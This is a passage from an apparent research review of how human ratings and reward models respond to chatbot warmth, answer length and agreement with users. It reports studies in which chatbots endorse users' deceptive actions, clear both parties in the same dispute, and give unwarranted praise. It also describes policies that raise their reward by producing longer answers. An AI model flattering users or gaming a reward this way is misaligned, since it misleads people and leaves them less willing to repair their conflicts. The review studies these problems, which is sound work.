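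| Rating | Chatbot's answer, credited to a physician | Chatbot's answer, credited to a chatbot | Physician's answer, credited to a physician | Physician's answer, credited to a chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empathy | 3.65 | 3.30 | 2.58 | 2.33 |
| Quality | 4.19 | 3.94 | 3.22 | 3.10 |
| Trust | 3.94 | 3.58 | 3.12 | 2.76 |
| Would like a doctor to reply this way | 3.86 | 3.45 | 2.79 | 2.60 |
| How good the answer was | 4.05 | 3.66 | 2.95 | 2.78 |

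Labeling an answer as a physician's raised its empathy rating by 0.35 points if the chatbot had written it and by 0.25 if a physician had. Who actually wrote the answer made a larger difference, about one point under either label. A separate paired comparison in the study found a smaller difference, with averages of 3.25 and 2.60. The stated author matters less in training data where raters compare two chatbot answers, because both have the same kind of author.

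The four conditions ranked in the same order on all five ratings. The chatbot's answers may have been better in every respect, or the ratings may reflect a halo effect. The study cannot distinguish these explanations, because each participant gave all five ratings to the same answer.

Eleven research assistants, who did not know who had written the texts, coded them for thirteen features on a three-point scale. The chatbot's answers contained more validation of the patient's emotions or experience (1.81 against 1.19), more reassurance (1.75 against 1.46) and more praise for seeking help (1.26 against 1.09). Some other differences were larger. The physicians' answers seemed much more hurried (2.42 against 1.11), while the chatbot's showed more active listening and more collaborative language. The chatbot's answers also contained more biomedical information, so the two sets differed in content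 as well as tone.

Ruben and colleagues then grouped features that tended to occur together and used the groups to predict empathy ratings. Two groups predicted higher ratings for the chatbot's answers. One included validation, reassurance, praise and active listening, and the other combined an unhurried manner with collaborative language. Together with two groups that did not predict the ratings, they explained 22% of the variation. A similar analysis explained 62% for the physicians' answers, but it put the unhurried manner in the same group as validation and reassurance, so it doesn't show whether validation would have helped in an answer that seemed rushed.

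The design also cannot separate these features from length. The 65 questions were representative of the original set in length, so the chatbot's answers were probably still several times as long as the physicians'. A fifty-word answer may seem hurried because of its tone or because it is short, and the predictions did not account for word count. To isolate the effect of validation, researchers would need pairs of otherwise similar answers of equal length, one with validating sentences and one without.

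The coding also does not show whether raters reward agreement, because it counted validation of emotions and experience but had no separate category for endorsing a patient's beliefs. In the study's sample exchange, a 28-year-old fears that he has a narrowed aorta and may not live past 35. The chatbot validates the feeling by calling his anxiety understandable, but says it is difficult to tell whether he has the condition. Participants could reward such an answer for its warmth without rewarding sycophancy.

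*Third-party evaluators perceive AI as more compassionate than expert humans* (Ovsyannikova, Oldemburgo de Mello and Inzlicht, 2025) uses a broader category of validation. Across its four experiments, 556 participants read short first-person accounts of good and bad experiences, each followed by one reply from GPT-4 and one from a person chosen or trained for empathy. In the first two experiments, the human replies came from the five of ten online writers whom the research team ranked as most compassionate. In the last two, they came from five trained volunteers at a Toronto crisis line.

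GPT-4's replies scored higher for compassion in all four experiments, by 0.46 to 0.61 points on a five-point scale. In the first experiment with crisis-line workers, GPT-4's lead was 0.83 points when participants did not know who wrote each reply and 0.38 when they did. Participants preferred its reply 74% of the time without author labels and 62% with them. The main analyses do not adjust for reply length. The crisis-line workers may also have been at a disadvantage in writing because they were trained for telephone calls, where tone of voice can convey concern.

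In the fourth experiment, participants also rated how understanding, validating and caring each reply was. GPT-4 led on all three, with 3.54 against 3.24 for validation and a wider margin for caring. But Ovsyannikova and colleagues counted agreeing with the narrator as part of validation, along with validating their feelings, so a reply could score higher by taking the narrator's side. GPT-4's lead on the three qualities statistically explained part of its lead in compassion, but the same participants gave all the ratings, so a halo effect could also have contributed.

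### Different raters, different verdicts

Other medical studies have mostly found the same lead for chatbots. Richter, Buszello and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of Large Language Model–Based AI Tools on Physician-Patient Communication*, reviewed ten studies, including the one by Ayers and colleagues. In five of six direct comparisons, raters found the chatbot's answers more empathetic than the physicians'. The reviewers could pool results from four studies, which showed an average lead of about one standard deviation (95% confidence interval 0.44 to 1.60). But the chatbots' text was also longer, and pooling studies cannot remove a confounder they share.

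Newer models still score better than physicians on empathy, though not equally well. *Development and Pilot Evaluation of a Standardized and Accessible Rubric (OMNI)* compares replies from GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro with Reddit replies tagged as physicians'. Assessors gave the physicians' replies more negative ratings on nine of ten qualities, including empathy. They also disagreed that a reply was empathetic more often for GPT-5 than for Gemini.

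The results differed when cancer patients rated replies from real consultations. In *Application of AI Chatbot in Responding to Asynchronous Text-Based Messages From Patients*, Bai, Wang and colleagues (2025) collected 4,257 text consultations with 17 oncologists in China and had GPT-4 answer the same patients' messages. Three oncologists and 20 cancer patients in treatment then rated the empathy of both sets of replies.

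For messages about treatment decisions, the patients gave the doctors' replies a median of 4 out of 5 for empathy and the chatbot's a median of 2. They rated 70% of the doctors' replies and 17% of the chatbot's "great" or "excellent". The three oncologists gave those ratings to 30% of the doctors' replies and 47% of the chatbot's. The two groups disagreed less about messages asking for an explanation of symptoms or test results. The patients gave both sets of replies to these messages a median of 4 and slightly favoured the doctors', while the oncologists clearly favoured the chatbot's.

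The patients' low empathy ratings may partly reflect other problems with the chatbot's advice. They rated only about half of its replies at least moderately trustworthy on treatment decisions, compared with 93% of the doctors', and found the chatbot's replies less complete. This may have been another halo effect, or the patients may have felt that a doctor who cared would have answered the whole question. GPT-4 also had less information, because Bai and colleagues gave it only the patients' side of each conversation. The doctors were answering people who had consulted them, some of them existing patients, whereas the physicians on Reddit were volunteers replying to strangers.

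The choice of raters could reverse which style of reply a reward model favours. On questions about treatment, a model trained on the oncologists' ratings would probably favour GPT-4's style, while one trained on the patients' ratings would favour the doctors'. Before correcting the labels for anything else, a developer would need to decide whose impression of warmth the chatbot should satisfy.

Raters may also respond to who they think wrote an answer, even when the researchers hide the author. In *Human vs. artificial intelligence*, a study of advice about medicines, evaluators correctly identified ChatGPT's answers at least 98.6% of the time. Muthukumar's participants were less consistent, correctly identifying the chatbot's reply between 30% and 80% of the time, depending on the scenario. Participants in the study by Ruben and colleagues gave lower ratings to text credited to a chatbot,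 so recognition would probably reduce a chatbot's ratings. In the medicines study, physicians outperformed ChatGPT overall even though their answers were shorter, with a median of 77 words against ChatGPT's 186.

### Testing automatic scores against human ratings

Collecting human ratings is slow, so developers would like a program to judge warmth instead. In *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability*, Shi, Mehreen and colleagues (2026) tested how often several automatic evaluators agree with people about which of two answers is more empathetic. One was SocioT Warmth, Cheng and colleagues' measure, which uses GPT-2 to compare how well an answer fits warm and cold speakers. Others were LLM judges and smaller models the researchers trained on existing empathy ratings.

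For each question, GPT-4o wrote an empathetic answer and a non-empathetic one with similar practical content, and GPT-4o-mini wrote a short neutral one. Three to five people rated each answer from 1 to 5, and nobody saw more than one answer to the same question. The researchers ranked the answers in each pair by their median ratings. An evaluator counted as agreeing with people if it ranked the pair the same way.

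SocioT Warmth agreed with people on only 31% of the pairs, while GPT-4o agreed on 78% and Gemini 2.5 Flash on 80%. But these figures average two kinds of pair with very different results:

| Evaluator | Empathetic against non-empathetic, similar length | Empathetic against short neutral | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 59.7% | 99.7% | 79.7% |
| GPT-4o | 57.2% | 98.7% | 77.9% |
| Best classifier trained by Shi and colleagues | 60.7% | 90.7% | 75.7% |
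| SocioT Warmth | 50.7% | 11.7% | 31.2% |

In one example, a user has packed all the kitchen utensils before a move and has nothing to eat a takeaway with. The empathetic answer is about 50 words long. It acknowledges the frustration, suggests chopsticks or borrowing from a neighbour, and tells the user not to be too hard on themselves. The non-empathetic answer gives similar advice in nearly 70 words. The short neutral answer gives only practical suggestions, in 15 words.

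The LLM judges agreed with people almost perfectly when the more empathetic answer was also much longer. A program that only counted words would probably have done almost as well on those pairs. When the lengths were similar, the judges' agreement with people fell below 60%, so the overall figures of 78% and 80% are a poor measure of how well the judges recognise empathy apart from length.

Length accounts for only part of the drop. Shi and colleagues also toned down stock apologies and reassurances in these answers, which made the difference in empathy subtler. For instance, the non-empathetic answer about the utensils says that these things happen to everyone, which some readers would find kind. The researchers also counted near-ties as disagreements, which lowered the scores further. A test that matched length but kept a large difference in tone would show more clearly how much the judges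 depend on length.

SocioT Warmth did little better than chance on the pairs of similar length, and it usually ranked the short neutral answer above the empathetic one. It therefore appears to favor short replies, the opposite of the length bias that Ayers and colleagues suspected in their evaluators. The scores for eight short replies that Shi and colleagues wrote as a further test fit this pattern. "Just OK." received the highest score, 0.187, while a 23-word reply that expressed sympathy and offered to listen received the lowest, 0.091. One possible reason is that the measure scores replies by who might be speaking, not by how empathetic they are, and friends often give each other curt replies.

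SocioT Warmth may still be useful for tracking changes in a chatbot's general style. When Shi and colleagues trained three models to be warmer, its average score rose for all three, as did most of the other evaluators' scores. But a reward has to rank different answers to the same question, and the measure did worst at that. A policy trained to maximise it could learn to give replies like "Just OK." to someone who needed comfort.

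## Length bias in reward models and its reversal in newer ones

Few measures favour an answer as short as "Just OK." Reward models have more often scored longer answers higher, whether or not the extra text was worth reading. Length bias means that the reward changes with an answer's length even though its content stays the same. Nearly all the evidence on it concerns helpfulness or overall preference labels, not friendliness. Several newer reward models instead penalise long answers on at least one kind of question.

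### Why longer answers earn more reward

Longer answers often contain more information. A reply that explains how to contest a parking fine and gives the deadline is longer than one that omits the deadline, and most people would choose it. A reward model that gives some credit for length will therefore predict people's choices better than one that gives none.

Preference data usually favor longer answers. *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* (Zhao, Cai and colleagues, 2025) used comparisons from Anthropic's helpful-and-harmless dataset, where people preferred the longer answer in 58% of the test pairs. The paper's reward models, trained on this data, exaggerated the skew. One built on the language model Qwen2.5-7B matched the human choice in 80.7% of pairs when people preferred the longer answer, but in only 56.9% when they preferred the shorter one. For one built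 on Gemma2-9B, the figures were 80.9% and 47.6%, the latter slightly below chance.

Length is also easy for a model to detect. In *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention*, Shinoda, Nishida and Nishida (2026) searched two reward models for neurons whose activity tracked length and formatting, and found them mainly in the early layers. Judging whether an explanation is right, or whether a consoling remark is kind, is much harder. The earlier calculation about agreement therefore also applies to length, and a reward model can learn to score longer responses higher even if no rater cared about length.

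In *Loose lips sink ships*, Shen, Zheng and colleagues (2023) scored 4,000 answers with a reward model trained on the helpful-and-harmless data. The scores rose strongly with length, and they treated length as a confounder. The relation is not always linear. In one of Zhao and colleagues' reward models, the reward rose steadily up to about 100 tokens (words or pieces of words), then flattened and sometimes dipped.

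### What a reward for length alone achieved

*A Long Way to Go* (Singhal, Xu and colleagues, 2023), the founding study, asked how much of the apparent improvement in chatbots after reinforcement learning was simply added length. Earlier researchers had noticed that answers grew longer after this training, but had mostly dismissed it as a side effect of the algorithm.

The researchers used three datasets, all meant to capture helpfulness. WebGPT contains 19,600 comparisons in which people judged long answers to open-ended questions. Stack contains technical questions from the Stack Exchange sites, and upvotes determine which of two answers counts as better. RLCD contains conversations for which a language model wrote both replies, one of them after being told, for example, to be unhelpful, so its labels involve no human choice. For each dataset, they trained a reward model and then a policy,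 starting from language models with 7 billion parameters.

| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average answer before training (tokens) | 100 | 203 | 59 |
| Average answer after training (tokens) | 230 | 257 | 94 |
| Gain in reward | 0.82 | 0.89 | 0.94 |
| Share of the gain not due to length | 2.0% | 53.4% | 27.2% |
| Win rate after normal training | 58% | 58% | 63% |
| Win rate after training on length alone | 56% | 59% | 64% |
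| Win rate of the longest of eight untrained answers | 48% | 57% | 52% |

To separate the effect of length from the rest of the gain in reward, they sorted answers by length into 20-token groups and compared each group's average reward before and after training. Suppose, as an invented example, that 100-token answers score 0 before training and 200-token answers score 0.80. Training then moves the policy from 100-token answers to 200-token ones and raises the score at either length by 0.02. The average reward goes up by 0.82, but only 0.02 of that comes from anything other than length.

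On WebGPT the real figures were almost as lopsided, with about 2% of the rise in reward not due to length. That estimate is rough because answers from before and after training barely overlapped in length, so few length groups contained both. Singhal and colleagues therefore repeated the training with three times the usual penalty for drifting from the starting model. The reward then rose by only 0.20, and 15% of that rise was not due to length. Stack's share may be higher partly because its answers were already close to the maximum length before training and had little room to grow.

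In the second experiment they discarded the learned reward model and used a formula that counts tokens:

$$R^*(y) = 1 - \left|\frac{\text{len}(y)}{L} - 1\right|$$

Here len(y) is the length of the answer and L is the target length, set at 156 tokens for WebGPT. The reward depends only on length, so any answer of 78 tokens scores 0.5, any answer of 156 scores 1, and any answer of 234 scores 0.5.

LLM judges then compared each trained policy with its starting model on 500 new questions. Training on length alone did about as well as training on the learned reward, and slightly better on two of the three datasets. To test whether the judges simply favoured long answers, Singhal and colleagues drew eight answers from the starting model and kept the longest. On WebGPT and RLCD, these answers were longer than those of the policy trained on length, yet they won only about half the time. So the judges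 were not deciding on length alone, and the policy trained on length had also improved in some other way.

The researchers suggest that the drift penalty was responsible. Repetitive or rambling text would stray far from the starting model's output, so the policy had to produce more descriptive text instead. When they removed the penalty, the win rate fell to 53% on WebGPT and 51% on RLCD. A reward for length can apparently produce useful detail, as long as something else penalizes padding.

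The published samples include both. Asked in a multiple-choice question what a magnet can separate, the model first answered "paper cups and plastic cups". After normal training it correctly chose the iron and aluminium nails, and also went through the other options. Asked why adults don't roll out of bed, it first gave one sentence about muscle memory and control of the body during sleep. After training it wrote a long paragraph that brought in medical conditions and medication, and concluded that staying in bed is mostly a matter of choice and comfort.

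Singhal and colleagues traced the problem mainly to the reward models. The data had only a slight skew, since always picking the longer answer would match the labels 55.7% of the time on WebGPT, 59.6% on Stack and 63.1% on RLCD. But when a reward model scored eight answers to the same question, its scores correlated with length at 0.72, 0.55 and 0.67 respectively. The researchers then tracked the score gap for each comparison over several passes through the data. For most comparisons the gap stayed near zero, so the reward model had learned little from them. It became confident on a small set of easy examples, and in most of these the label favored the longer answer. When it was confidently wrong, the label overwhelmingly favored the shorter answer.

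The length bias depends on what the labels measure. When Singhal and colleagues trained a reward model on Anthropic's harmlessness comparisons, its scores had a correlation of about −0.3 with length, and the policy's answers did not get longer. A brief refusal is often the most harmless reply. Empathy ratings closely followed length in several of the medical studies, so friendliness labels are probably more like helpfulness labels, but this is a guess until someone trains a reward model on them.

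### Newer reward models and the penalty for verbosity

Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, tested whether these biases survive in recent reward models. They chose five that anyone can download:

- Skywork-Llama-8B, Skywork-Qwen-8B and Skywork-Qwen-0.6B, from the Skywork-Reward-V2 family. They share a training method but start from different language models, and Skywork-Llama-8B led the public RewardBench 2 ranking at the time.
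- AllenAI-Llama-8B, from the Allen Institute for AI, which also scored near the top.
- DeBERTa, an older reward model that the OpenAssistant project released in 2023, named after the language model it builds on.

For *Skywork-Reward-V2*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) collected 40 million comparisons and kept 26 million. Human annotators verified a small part of them, using search engines to check facts and having code run to see whether it worked. Language models labelled many more, guided by similar human-verified comparisons. The developers also repeatedly looked for new examples like those their current reward model got wrong. The resulting labels still record overall preference.

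Fein and colleagues tested for length bias using school mathematics problems, where a solution can be longer or shorter without changing the answer. A language model attempted each problem 100 times, and the researchers took one correct and one wrong solution of similar length, averaging 171 and 184 words. The same language model then rewrote the correct solution with more explanation and context, which raised its average length to 477 words. A reward model without length bias should choose the correct solution over the wrong one equally often, whether the correct solution is the original or the longer version.

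| Reward model | Chose the correct solution (171 words) | Chose the correct solution (477 words) | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 49.5% | 83.7% | +34.2 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 75.2% | 67.7% | −7.5 |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 79.3% | 67.5% | −11.8 |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 84.9% | 71.0% | −13.9 |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 81.2% | 56.2% | −25.0 |

DeBERTa could not distinguish correct solutions from wrong ones when their lengths were similar, so its 83.7% on the long solutions reflects length rather than correctness. The four newer models could distinguish them, but less often when the correct solution was long. AllenAI-Llama-8B scored a short wrong solution above a long correct one on 44% of the problems, compared with 19% when both were short.

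Fein and colleagues attribute the reversal to the newer models' training data, which the developers had curated to remove the preference for verbose answers. This is plausible, but the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the data. DeBERTa differs from the others in age and design as well as data, and the three Skywork models, which share a training method, differ in how much they lost. The expanded solutions may also be worse than the originals. A fairly small language model wrote them, and stretching the solution to a simple sum to nearly 500 words is likely to introduce repetition and small errors, which a reward model could reasonably score lower.

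The reversal also seems narrower than the table suggests. Fein and colleagues drew 64 answers to each of several hundred questions and measured how reward varied with length among answers to the same question. On mathematics problems, the correlations for the four newer models were close to zero, between −0.02 and 0.03. On general instructions, the correlation was −0.06 for AllenAI-Llama-8B and 0.07 to 0.13 for the Skywork models. DeBERTa's correlation was positive on both. A newer reward model may thus score a deliberately padded solution lower and still slightly favor longer answers in ordinary use. The reward models that Bharadwaj and colleagues tested on everyday chatbot questions also favored longer answers, much more than people did.

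Other recent tests show that whether a reward model appears biased toward length depends on the test. Shinoda and colleagues divided the comparisons in RewardBench, the predecessor of RewardBench 2, by whether the better answer was longer or shorter. A reward model called FsfairX picked the better answer 95% of the time when it was longer and 78% when it was shorter. INF-ORM, a larger model with 70 billion parameters, scored 97% and 96%, so it appears to have no length bias on this test.

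INF-ORM did far worse on a second test, RM-Bench, which has three versions of every correct and every wrong answer: concise, detailed, and detailed with formatting (*AdaJudge*, 2026). INF-ORM scored the correct answer higher 93% of the time when the correct answer was more elaborate, but only 52% when the wrong answer was more elaborate. Length and formatting change together in these pairs, so headings and bold text may account for some of the gap.

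### Useful detail and padding

Reward models may sometimes be right to favor longer answers. Bu, Huo and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Excess and Deficiency*, argue that the right length depends on the question. They suggest that people who ask for an explanation suitable for a five-year-old usually want a fuller answer, while people who ask what gives garlic its spice want a direct one. If so, removing the influence of length everywhere would make a reward model worse at predicting what people want.

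Bu and colleagues' main evidence comes from WebGPT. A standard reward model's choice differed from the human's on 19% of "length-sensitive" comparisons, and on about 45% after either of two established methods for removing length bias was applied. But the researchers classified comparisons by which answer had won, rather than by reading the questions. A comparison was length-sensitive if the longer answer had won and length-neutral if the shorter one had. Any reward model that stops favouring length will probably do worse on a set chosen this way, whatever the users wanted. Zhao and colleagues make the same point about their own data, noting that a program that only counted words would score 100% on such a set. Bu and colleagues' study has better evidence from four advice forums, on academia, cooking, baking and law, where the link between length and people's ratings was stronger on some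 than on others.

The objection requires a way to distinguish useful detail from padding. Removing useful detail, such as a necessary step, a deadline or a reason to trust the answer, would leave the user worse off, while removing padding would not. A reward model that scores an answer higher for useful detail is responding to content, but it has a length bias if it does the same for padding.

In *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations*, Hu, Song and colleagues (2024) tested a similar distinction with GPT-4 as the judge. They divided an answer's quality into desirability, which includes correctness and consistency, and "information mass", the amount of information in the answer. They had GPT-4 rewrite its answers and compared the new versions with the originals. Answers pasted three times, which were longer but contained no new information, lost to the originals more often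 than they won. So did answers filled with broad, unrelated details. Answers that covered the relevant points more thoroughly beat the originals, which in turn beat concise versions.

The judge therefore did not reward length by itself, at least when the padding was this crude. Subtler padding is harder to test with Hu and colleagues' measure, which estimates information from how unpredictable the text is, given the question. An irrelevant remark can be as unpredictable as a helpful one. Their results also concern an LLM judge and may not apply to reward models.

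The distinction is fairly easy to draw in a mathematics solution, because the reader needs the steps and can do without the rest, but a consoling reply has no equivalent set of necessary steps. Suppose a user writes that her father has moved into a hospice and that she feels guilty because she stayed home with a sick child last weekend instead of visiting him. A chatbot could reply in seven words: "I'm sorry. You shouldn't blame yourself, though." It could also add that her child needed her, that one missed weekend does not cancel the months of visits she has described, and offer to help her think about what to say to him tomorrow.

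The short reply already contains the sympathy and the advice, and the three additions in the longer one give her hardly any new facts. They do give her evidence that the chatbot took in what she wrote. Warmth depends on what the reader infers about the writer's intentions, so these additions may be what makes the reply warm. That makes the definition of length bias hard to apply here, because no one can shorten the reply much without changing its content.

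Consoling replies can still contain padding. The chatbot might instead add that this must be really hard, that her feelings are valid, that many people go through similar things and that she should remember to take care of herself. Each remark is kind, and one of them may well comfort her. But all four would fit almost any sad message, and by the fourth she may suspect that nobody has read hers. A sentence's fitting other people's problems is only a rough sign of padding, because "I'm so sorry" fits them all and few people would want it cut.

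A developer could use the same contrast to check a reward model by scoring three versions of each reply: the short one, one with additions that respond to the user's situation, and one padded to the same length with stock phrases. If both long versions score equally far above the short one, the model is probably rewarding length. If only the specific additions raise the score, it is responding to something closer to care. Newer models might score both long versions below the short one, as they sometimes did with mathematics, and a chatbot trained on that reward would learn to be curt with people in distress.

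## Agreement, praise and validation in preference labels and reward models

A reply to someone's situation usually has to take a position on it. The woman whose father had moved into a hospice had done nothing wrong, so a chatbot could comfort her without writing anything false. Comforting a user who is upset but at fault is harder, because the easiest way to sound friendly is to take their side.

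### Four friendly acts in one reply

Suppose a user writes that she borrowed her brother's car, dented it on a post and kept quiet about it. He found the dent the next morning, and they had a bitter quarrel. She feels awful. She adds that she was going to tell him eventually, and that the repair won't cost him anything because he has insurance. A chatbot could put four friendly sentences into its reply:

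| Act | Sentence in the reply | What would justify it |
|---|---|---|
| Acknowledging a feeling | "Quarrels with family hurt, and it makes sense that you feel awful." | She does feel awful |
| Praising the person | "You're obviously a caring sister." | Evidence of care, which her message barely contains |
| Endorsing an action | "You were right to wait for a good moment to tell him." | A good reason for staying silent |
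| Agreeing with a factual claim | "And with his insurance, the repair won't cost him a thing." | A policy that pays the whole bill, which most don't |

A rater asked which of two replies is friendlier could give credit for any of these sentences. Only the acknowledgement of her feelings is true regardless of what happened to the car. A reply could open with that acknowledgement, then suggest that she apologise and offer to pay, and still sound warm.

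Li, Barry and colleagues (2026), in *When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy*, propose a rule for telling such acts apart. A reply is sycophantic if the user offers a cue, such as a belief or a flattering self-image, the reply shifts toward that cue, and the shift reduces accuracy, scrutiny or necessary correction. Sympathy for the sister meets only the first two conditions, but praise meets all three if it leaves her thinking she has nothing to make up for. The rule is sensible, but the third condition is hard to judge because someone must decide what the reply should have included. Li and colleagues have tested the rule on only 48 items so far.

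### What researchers count as sycophancy

Researchers disagree about which of these acts count as sycophancy. In *What Counts as AI Sycophancy?*, Ye, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) reviewed 70 papers and sorted the behaviours in them along two dimensions. The first is whether a behaviour concerns the user's position, as when a chatbot endorses an action or a factual claim, or the user as a person, as when it praises her or validates her emotions. The second is whether the behaviour is explicit or implicit.

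Of the 70 papers, 44 studied explicit agreement with checkable claims. Only 12 studied explicit praise, 11 explicit validation of emotions, and 5 subtler protection of a user's feelings through tone or omission. Most of the evidence on sycophancy therefore concerns factual agreement, which is probably the least characteristic of a friendly reply among these four behaviors.

Ye and colleagues then asked 106 experts to rate 24 behaviours from −3 (highly non-sycophantic) to +3 (highly sycophantic). Although 94.3% of the experts agreed that sycophancy is a significant problem in current AI systems, they agreed much less on how sycophantic each behaviour was. A single expert's ratings had a reliability of 0.18, which means that only about 18% of the variation came from differences between the behaviours, and the rest from differences between experts and from noise. Averaging over all 106 experts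 raised the reliability to 0.96, so the group's ranking of the behaviours was stable.

Dropping a correct answer after the user pushes back received the highest average rating. Unwarranted praise averaged 1.74, and shifting to match the user's stance in an interpersonal conflict averaged 1.34. Deferring through tone or by avoiding criticism averaged only 0.21, close to neutral. So if a developer asked one expert to mark the sycophantic replies in a dataset, the labels would depend heavily on which expert was chosen, especially for replies with this subtler kind of deference.

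The disagreement also affects tests of chatbots. Ye and colleagues point out that Google's Gemini ranked as the most sycophantic model on SycEval, which tests whether a model abandons correct answers under pressure, but the least sycophantic on ELEPHANT, which scores advice on personal problems. Praise may need its own test. *Sycophantic Praise* (2026) reports that most excessive praise exaggerates the quality of something the user has made, so a test based on quarrels would miss much of it.

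### How often chatbots endorse what users did

Myra Cheng, who also developed the SocioT Warmth measure, led the group behind *ELEPHANT* (Cheng, Yu and colleagues, 2026). The paper uses the sociologist Erving Goffman's idea of "face", the self-image a person wants to maintain in front of others. It defines a reply as socially sycophantic if it protects the user's face too much, either by affirming them or by avoiding any challenge.

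Researchers gave 11 chatbots 3,027 requests for advice and compared the replies with ones people had written. The chatbots validated the user in 72% of cases, compared with 22% for people, and accepted the user's framing of the problem in 88%, compared with 60%. These gaps are hard to interpret on their own, because validation is often appropriate and strangers online can be blunter than a good adviser would be.

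Another of their tests avoids this problem. It uses 1,591 conflicts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly, and the forum had cleared the poster in every one. GPT-4o rewrote each story from the other party's point of view, and each chatbot then gave a one-word verdict on both versions. The chatbots cleared both sides in 48% of cases. A chatbot that does this cannot be applying a consistent standard, whatever the right standard is.

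*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, *Science*, 2026) measured how often chatbots endorse users' actions and how this affects people. Across 11 models, chatbots affirmed users' actions 49% more often than people did, even when the actions involved deception or illegality. This figure is relative, so if people affirmed 40 actions out of 100, the chatbots would affirm about 60.

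In three preregistered experiments with 2,405 participants, a single conversation with a sycophantic chatbot made people less willing to take responsibility and repair a conflict. The Decoder, a technology news site, reports that participants still preferred the sycophantic versions, and that neither a neutral, machine-like tone nor telling participants that an AI had written the reply weakened the effect. The tone result suggests that the harm came mainly from endorsing the action rather than from warmth.

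Earlier experiments by Rathje and colleagues (2025), which Ye and colleagues summarise, similarly separated two parts of a sycophantic conversation. Validating language mainly made the chatbot more enjoyable, while one-sided facts mainly made people's attitudes more extreme. A thumbs-up at the end of such a conversation would record the user's enjoyment but not their failure to apologise.

Willison (2026) quotes more recent figures that Anthropic published for its chatbot, Claude. An automatic classifier found sycophancy in 9% of conversations in which people sought personal guidance, but in 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality. The classifier checked for failure to push back, praise out of proportion to an idea's merit and lack of frankness, so sympathy alone should not have counted. The figures therefore cannot be compared with ELEPHANT's 72%, though relationships,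 the subject of many of the Reddit disputes, stand out here too.

### What people's choices reward

If people enjoy replies that take their side, their preference labels may favour such replies. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, made the first thorough attempt to find out. They took 15,000 of the crowdworkers' comparisons from Anthropic's helpfulness dataset. GPT-4 compared the replies in each pair on 23 features, such as whether one was more truthful, more empathetic or closer to the user's beliefs. The researchers then fitted a model that predicts the crowdworker's choice from these features:

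$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\alpha_1\phi_1 + \dots + \alpha_{23}\phi_{23})}}$$

Each φ is +1 if reply A has more of the feature, −1 if reply B has more, and 0 if they do not differ. Each α is the feature's weight. The formula is the same as the one for training a reward model, except that a weighted sum of named features replaces the difference between two scores. A feature with a weight of 0.24 would raise the chance of winning from 50% to 56% for the reply with more of it, if the replies were otherwise equal.

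The fitted model, using only the named features, predicted 71.3% of held-out choices, almost as many as a 52-billion-parameter reward model trained on the same data (about 72%). Each feature changed a reply's chance of being chosen by at most about six percentage points. Matching the user's beliefs, biases and preferences was consistently among the strongest features, though not always the strongest. Truthfulness also made a reply more likely to be chosen.

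The effect is modest, and there is a serious objection to calling it sycophancy. GPT-4 recorded whether a reply matched the user's beliefs but not whether those beliefs were right. Users are right about many things, so a rater who prefers the reply that agrees with the user may be preferring the correct one.

Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) tested this objection on three datasets in *From Preference Data to Personalization*. In Anthropic's helpful-and-harmless data, crowdworkers judged replies as if they had written the requests themselves. In Chatbot Arena, users vote on replies to their own questions. In Community Alignment, which was designed to study differences in values, annotators in five countries chose among four replies. An LLM judge labelled the validity of each claim a user made and scored each reply on a seven-step scale from strong challenge to explicit validation.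 The judge's decisions about inappropriate agreement matched human labels on about 92% of the examples checked.

The researchers report a gap, which is the percentage of comparisons in which the preferred reply was more agreeable minus the percentage in which it was less agreeable.

| Type of claim by the user | Anthropic data | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| All claims | +10.6 | +8.6 | +1.5 |
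| Valid, factual | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Valid, about the user's own actions or work | +15.1 | +11.5 | +3.1 |
| Contested, moral or interpersonal | +14.7 | +19.6 | +3.3 |
| Invalid, moral or interpersonal | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

In every dataset, the most common outcome was a tie, with both replies equally agreeable. When the replies differed, the preferred one was more agreeable about 59% of the time in the Anthropic data and Chatbot Arena, and about 52% of the time in Community Alignment. This weak preference is consistent with the counterfactual pairs of Bharadwaj and colleagues, where only the LLM judges clearly favoured agreement. But a reward model can exaggerate even a weak preference in its training data, as Zhao and colleagues found with length.

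The objection is largely right for the Anthropic data. The gap there was about 15 points for valid claims but only 3.4 for invalid claims about morals or relationships, so much of the weight that Sharma and colleagues found may reflect warranted agreement. In Chatbot Arena, however, the gap was widest for these invalid claims. The sister's view that she could fairly keep quiet about the dent is one such claim, and a Chatbot Arena user with that view would be voting on replies to her own story. The gap there also grew with the stakes, from 7.8 points when little depended on the claim to 16.3 when a lot did, whereas in the Anthropic data it shrank from 12.5 to 2.9.

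The Community Alignment annotators, by contrast, preferred the less agreeable reply slightly when the user was wrong about a moral or interpersonal matter, and more clearly, by 7.7 points, when the user made an unsupported claim about what kind of person they were. Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggest that the way each project collected its labels may explain such differences, because someone choosing a favourite chatbot has a different task from someone taking part in a study of values. The datasets also contain different questions and replies, so the comparison cannot show how much the annotators' role mattered.

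A reward model can learn to favour agreement in general even from examples where agreement was warranted, as it did from warmth labels in the earlier calculation. Bhattacharjee and colleagues raise this possibility and recommend rebalancing the data so that the preference for agreement is not concentrated where users need correction.

*Social Sycophancy* (Cheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025), an early version of the ELEPHANT work, also examined preference labels, with metrics that come closer to separating the four friendly acts. It compared the preferred and rejected replies to 1,404 requests for personal advice from three preference datasets. The preferred replies contained more emotional validation and more indirect language, but they were no more likely to accept the user's framing of the problem. This suggests that raters of personal advice liked sympathy but did not especially reward replies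 for accepting a doubtful premise. The comparison did not cover endorsement of the user's actions, which the researchers measured only on the Reddit disputes, where the forum had supplied a verdict.

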